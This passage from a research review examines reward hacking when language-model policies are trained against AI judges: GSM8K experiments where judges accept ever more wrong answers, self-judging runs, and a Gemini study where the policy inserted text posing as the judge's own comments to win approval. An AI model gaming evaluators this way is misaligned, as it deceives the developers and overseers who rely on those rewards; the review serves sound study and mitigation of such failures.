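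Liu and colleagues recommend against relying on a single judge model or benchmark. They suggest training judges on adversarial outputs, updating prompts and rubrics as new tricks appear, and combining several judges. In this experiment, though, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 would have outvoted a third judge that detected the deception.

The experiment had only one gold judge, and its policies had at most 8 billion parameters. The description of what they learned is based mainly on about 100 outputs from one policy, late in its training. In another team's experiment, a policy trained against RRM-32B collapsed. RRM-32B had learned from verdict rewards without a gold judge's reasoning, so the collapse is consistent with the ablation, but it adds only one case. People also didn't grade the policies' answers at successive points in training, which could have shown whether the slow improvement before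 step 700 was real and only the later jump was deception. If so, stopping early would have left the developer with a better policy. Experiments like Wang's, which use mathematics problems with known answers, don't depend on a gold judge.

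## Judges tested against known answers: acceptance rises and accuracy does not

School mathematics problems have known answers, which an experimenter can hide from the judge and use to check whether the policy is improving. Haosen Wang ran this test in October 2026 with twelve pairings of a policy and a judge. The judges accepted more and more of the policies' answers, but the policies hardly got better at solving the problems. These judges answer yes or no without writing out any reasoning, so the study measures the problem that judges that reason would have to solve, without showing that they fail to solve it.

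### A yes-or-no judge and a hidden answer key

The problems come from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Wang fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 2,000 worked solutions. After fine-tuning, the smaller model solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger solved 61%. Wang then trained each model with GRPO for at least 150 steps on 5,473 other problems, and the model wrote eight answers each time it attempted a problem.

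The judges were eight ordinary chat models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A judge read the problem and the proposed solution, and the prompt asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" as its next word:

reward = σ(a × (score of Yes − score of No) + b),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Wang fitted a and b for each judge on answers that the policies wrote before training. A judge counts as accepting an answer if the reward passes a threshold, set so that the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers at the start.

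The table shows each pairing before training and after 150 steps. AUC is the probability that the judge initially scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Depth is how far the acceptance rate for wrong answers moved from its starting value towards 100%, averaged over steps 101 to 150.

| Policy | Judge | AUC at start | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Depth |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
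| 0.5B | OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 0.5B | Llama 3B | 0.76 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.83 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 0.5B | OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.85 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.5B | Llama 8B | 0.84 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.67 |
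| 1.5B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.70 | not recorded | 0.61 → 0.47 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.97 |
| 1.5B | Llama 3B | 0.70 | 0.65 → 0.93 | 0.61 → 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.81 | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.41 |

Averaged over its runs, no pairing gained more than 0.04 in held-out accuracy at any checkpoint. Under the 3B Qwen judge, acceptance of the small policy's answers rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. By then, with only 25 of every 100 answers correct, at least 66 were wrong but accepted.

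To check whether the training recipe could improve accuracy at all, Wang repeated it with the true answers as the reward and tested the results on 500 problems. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.096. The smaller one's rose by 0.022, too little to distinguish from zero. So the judge's reward explains why the larger policy failed to improve, but the smaller policy might not have improved even with correct rewards. The judges still seem responsible for the smaller policy's losses. After 150 steps of training on true answers, it still solved 32% of the original held-out problems, but under six of its seven judges it solved between 2% and 30%.

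A developer who watched only the training problems could have missed all this, because accuracy on them rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairings. The policy samples its words at random during training, but the held-out test takes the most probable word each time. Wang measured accuracy both ways on the same problems after 50 steps. Under the 3B Qwen judge, the larger policy's sampled answers improved by 23 points, but its most probable answers improved by only 3.5, which is within the margin of error. The policy had mostly become more likely to give the answers it already favoured. This early rise is easily mistaken for learning, but it is not a sign of exploitation, because training on true answers had the same effect.

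The wrong answers that the judges accepted look like ordinary schoolwork. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, then gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. The 7B Qwen judge gave this answer a reward of 0.82, though it would have caught the error if it had done the final addition itself. Wang classified 220 accepted answers by their first error and found 127 with a wrong plan, 54 with an arithmetic slip and 28 with a misread quantity.

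### The judge's accuracy or its lead over the policy

Wang also tested two explanations for how quickly policies exploit a judge. One is that the speed depends on the capability gap between judge and policy, so a developer would need a better judge every time the policy improved. The other is that it depends on the judge's own accuracy, so a good enough judge could remain useful as policies grow.

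The study defines the gap as

gap = ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)) − ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)),

with the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy both taken before training. The small policy and the 3B judge have a gap of 2.40, and the larger policy and the 7B judge have a gap of 1.49. If the gap set the pace, the first pairing should hold out at least as long. Instead, its judge was halfway to accepting every wrong answer after about 26 steps, compared with 90 steps for the other. A second comparison planned in advance pointed the same way, with 19 steps for the larger gap and 37 for the smaller.

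Over all 12 pairings, the depth of exploitation had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC, so more accurate judges generally ended up accepting fewer of the wrong answers they had initially rejected. The correlation with the gap was only −0.30, and its interval includes zero. But the difference between the two correlations is too uncertain to separate the accounts formally. This is partly because the gap is calculated by subtracting a constant for each policy from a measure of the judge's AUC, so the gap and the AUC always rank judges paired with the same policy in the same order. Only comparisons between policies can distinguish the effect of the gap from that of the AUC, and there were just two policies.

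AUC does not fully explain the exploitation either. The 7B OLMo and 8B Llama judges started with nearly the same AUC, but the small policy exploited the OLMo judge more deeply, at 0.85 compared with 0.67. The study also lacks a judge clearly weaker than its policy, since its one smaller judge, Qwen3 0.6B, solves the problems about as well as the policy does.

Accuracy was a poor guide to how often policies would exploit verifiers that compare an answer with a reference. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, policies exploited a fine-tuned verifier more often than its base model, even though the fine-tuned verifier had been more accurate (97.9% compared with 93.3%). Multiplying how often the policy already produced a pattern by how often the judge accepted it correctly predicted the first loophole in all 12 of the main runs that had one. The judge's acceptance rate alone did so in six. Policies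 that haven't been primed with the patterns may take longer to find them. Still, a judge can't be assessed entirely apart from its policy, because a weakness in the judge does no harm until the policy writes something that triggers it.

The creative-writing study by Raychev and colleagues varied both sizes over a wider range, with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and policies of 0.6 to 8 billion. It has no answer key, so its gold judge is a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes on stories, which agreed with 79% of the votes on held-out pairs. In a formula fitted to the results, doubling the judge's size was associated with a policy gain of 136 Elo points for verdict-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. Doubling the policy's size was associated with gains of 176 and 119 points, respectively. The formula has six coefficients for 16 combinations of models, so it is more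 a summary of these runs than the scaling law of the title. But increasing the judge's size still helped after the judge was larger than the policy. Among verdict-only judges for a 4B policy, the 14B one was the best.

Policy training in that study also discarded any pair of stories on which the judge's verdicts in the two orders contradicted each other. Nearly all the mistakes that reached the policy were therefore the same in both orders, and such mistakes don't cancel out.

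### What happens when the judge reasons

Late in one of the creative-writing runs, a reasoning judge's ratings rose while the gold judge's fell. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4B reasoning judge's rating of the 4B policy trained with it rose from 1,808 to 1,971. On the gold judge's separate scale, the same policy fell from 803 to 501, roughly the level of a policy trained with the untuned version of the reasoning judge. It is hard to know how much of this drop was a real decline in the stories, because the only reference was the gold judge, which is itself a learned model.

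An experiment on GSM8K comes closer to testing reasoning against known answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had one model write answers, judge them without a reference answer, and train on its own preferences. Zhou instructed the model to write its answers in a short format, with reasoning turned off, to leave plenty of room for mistakes. After two rounds, Qwen3-4B accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

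The share of answers that a judge accepts is

acceptance = accuracy × T + (1 − accuracy) × F,

where T is the share of correct answers it accepts and F the share of wrong ones. Since neither share can exceed 1, acceptance can't exceed accuracy by more than 1 − accuracy. Here that limit was 0.79 and the observed excess was 0.74, so the judge was accepting nearly everything it could wrongly accept. When the policy was free to reason, it solved about 84% of a related set of problems. The limit was then 0.16 and the excess 0.09. A small excess on easy problems is thus weak evidence that the judge is sound, because the policy makes few mistakes there for it to miss.

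Other judges missed many of the same errors. A 14B Qwen judge accepted 77% of the trained policy's wrong answers. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted about 65% on average over three runs. Zhou then used the panel as the training reward, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

When told to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. That figure fell to 1.2% when the prompt made the same judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases. It could solve 93% of the problems on its own, so it was able to catch these errors, and the proposed answer was evidently misleading it.

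The improvement occurs because a judge that reaches its answer independently and accepts only an exact match can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its acceptance rate for wrong answers therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. The judge that was only told to recompute accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, about ten times that rate, so it can't have been working independently.

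The order of the reasoning therefore matters. A rationale that begins from the proposed answer may only restate it, and RM-R1 already prompts the judge to solve reasoning questions before evaluating the answers. Zhou also trained policies with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over two rounds and three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policies' accuracy stayed roughly flat, however, so the reward prevented exploitation but taught them little mathematics.

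Having a judge write its own solution first helps only if the judge can do the task. When judges had to pick the best of 16 programs, this method reduced the gap between an 8B judge's acceptance rate and the share of working programs from 0.38 to 0.23. For a 1.7B judge, it increased the gap from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong. The method also can't easily reward a policy for solving problems that the judge can't solve, and an essay has no single answer for the judge to write down first.

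Google DeepMind ran the closest test of a judge that writes out its reasoning and stays fixed through a long training run. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the problems itself. It judged each solution eight times without seeing the reference answer, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts.

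The policy did learn from this judge. Its accuracy started slightly below the judge's and rose to 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a policy rewarded by the answer key. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, as Gao and colleagues had seen with scalar reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), which bases the reward on a model's answers to questions about the solution, also reports strong gains in accuracy followed by a late collapse. A better judge, or a policy with more to gain, can therefore produce real learning before exploitation takes over, unlike in Wang's experiment, where accuracy stayed flat.

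Kenton and colleagues also tested a judge with its reasoning turned off and its replies limited to fewer than fifty words. The policy exploited this judge faster, which is the most direct evidence here, measured against true answers, that reasoning protects a judge. But the protection was temporary, and averaging eight judgments didn't make it last.

As training went on, the judge's visible replies also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although its weights never changed. The policy had learned to write passages that posed as comments from the judge, among other tricks, and these appeared in nearly all its answers by 60% of the way through training. A judge that reasons carefully on a benchmark may therefore reason less carefully when it grades a policy whose text discourages it.

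The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge saw two solutions at once instead of one. Adding a second player, trained to write a short critique arguing against the solution, kept the judge's verdicts more reliable and raised the peak to 74.7%.

Another result in the paper suggests why exploitation is so persistent. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the policy rewarded by the answer key did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. The policy rewarded by the judge had a smaller gap between its rewards on the two sets. They infer that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics. This makes sense if a policy can reuse the same trick on every problem but has to work out each solution separately.

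### Rewards that state how sure the judge is

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, propose a reward that can be read as a probability. A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Among the answers it scores at 0.8, for example, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch sorts the scores into bins, ten in this case, and computes

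calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average score − share correct|.

A judge can be calibrated and still be useless. If 36% of a policy's answers are correct, a judge that gives every answer 0.36 has zero calibration error but can't tell correct answers from wrong ones, so the policy would learn nothing if GRPO used those scores as the reward.

The judge is a 27B Qwen model that FuturixAI, the company where both researchers work, adapted to choose among options instead of writing text. It reads the problem and the solution and assigns probabilities to "correct" and "incorrect". It does this with the options in both orders, and averaging the two results reduces position bias. A two-parameter correction then turns the average p into the reward:

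reward = σ(1.036 × ln(p / (1 − p)) − 0.556).

A probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71, and a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.36. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted the two numbers on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then kept them fixed. The policy's training used no reference answers.

They also removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so that the size of the differences in reward counts. Suppose seven answers in a group score 0.9 and one scores 0.8. Standard GRPO gives the lowest answer an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0 and the others 1, and so loses much of the information in a calibrated score. Without the division, the advantage is −0.09, so a slightly lower score leads to only a small correction.

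The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps on 5,584 competition problems. The table shows its accuracy on MATH500, a separate set of 500 problems, measured against the known answers.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---:|
| None (before training) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary yes-or-no readout of the same 27B base model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated decision reward | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

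Training on the calibrated reward worked as well as training on the answer key, to within about 1.6 points either way. The result with the random reward rules out the possibility that training on just any reward would have helped. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 51.7%. This is much better than any result in Wang's experiment, and it came from another judge that doesn't write out its reasoning.

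It is less clear that calibration was responsible. The ordinary readout was also averaged over orders and had its own two-parameter correction, so the two rewards differ in how FuturixAI adapted the model, and the experiment didn't test either one uncorrected. The 1.3-point difference between the two policies is also too small to be conclusive with one run each. Wang's reward also passed through a logistic function with two fitted numbers, and the policies still exploited it. A more obvious difference is the judge's accuracy. The 27B model scored a correct answer above a wrong one 95.6% of the time on the policy's own answers during training, while the best judge in Wang's experiment did so 88.5% of the time before training began.

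The calibration held as the policy changed. Over the 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training, the calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary readout. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy throughout, so it showed no sign of the growing excess over accuracy that marks exploitation. But 100 steps may be too few to show it. With Wang's most accurate judge and the small policy, exploitation took about 190 steps to reach the halfway mark, though steps in the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

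The judge was less well calibrated on harder problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems that the untrained model solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge gave the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy still improved, to 74.1% on MATH500, but a policy trained on the same problems with the answer key reached 75.3%. The judge was also overconfident about computer code, where only 74% of the answers with uncorrected scores above 0.9 were right. In both cases, the judge's scores were too high where more of the answers were wrong or the errors were harder to see, which is also where a policy can gain the most by exploiting the judge.

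Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the correction on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. For code, a hundred labels reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. Refitting makes the reward's average more accurate, but the correction preserves the order of the scores. If the judge scores a fluent wrong answer above a correct one, it will still do so after refitting, and the policy will still learn to write the wrong one.
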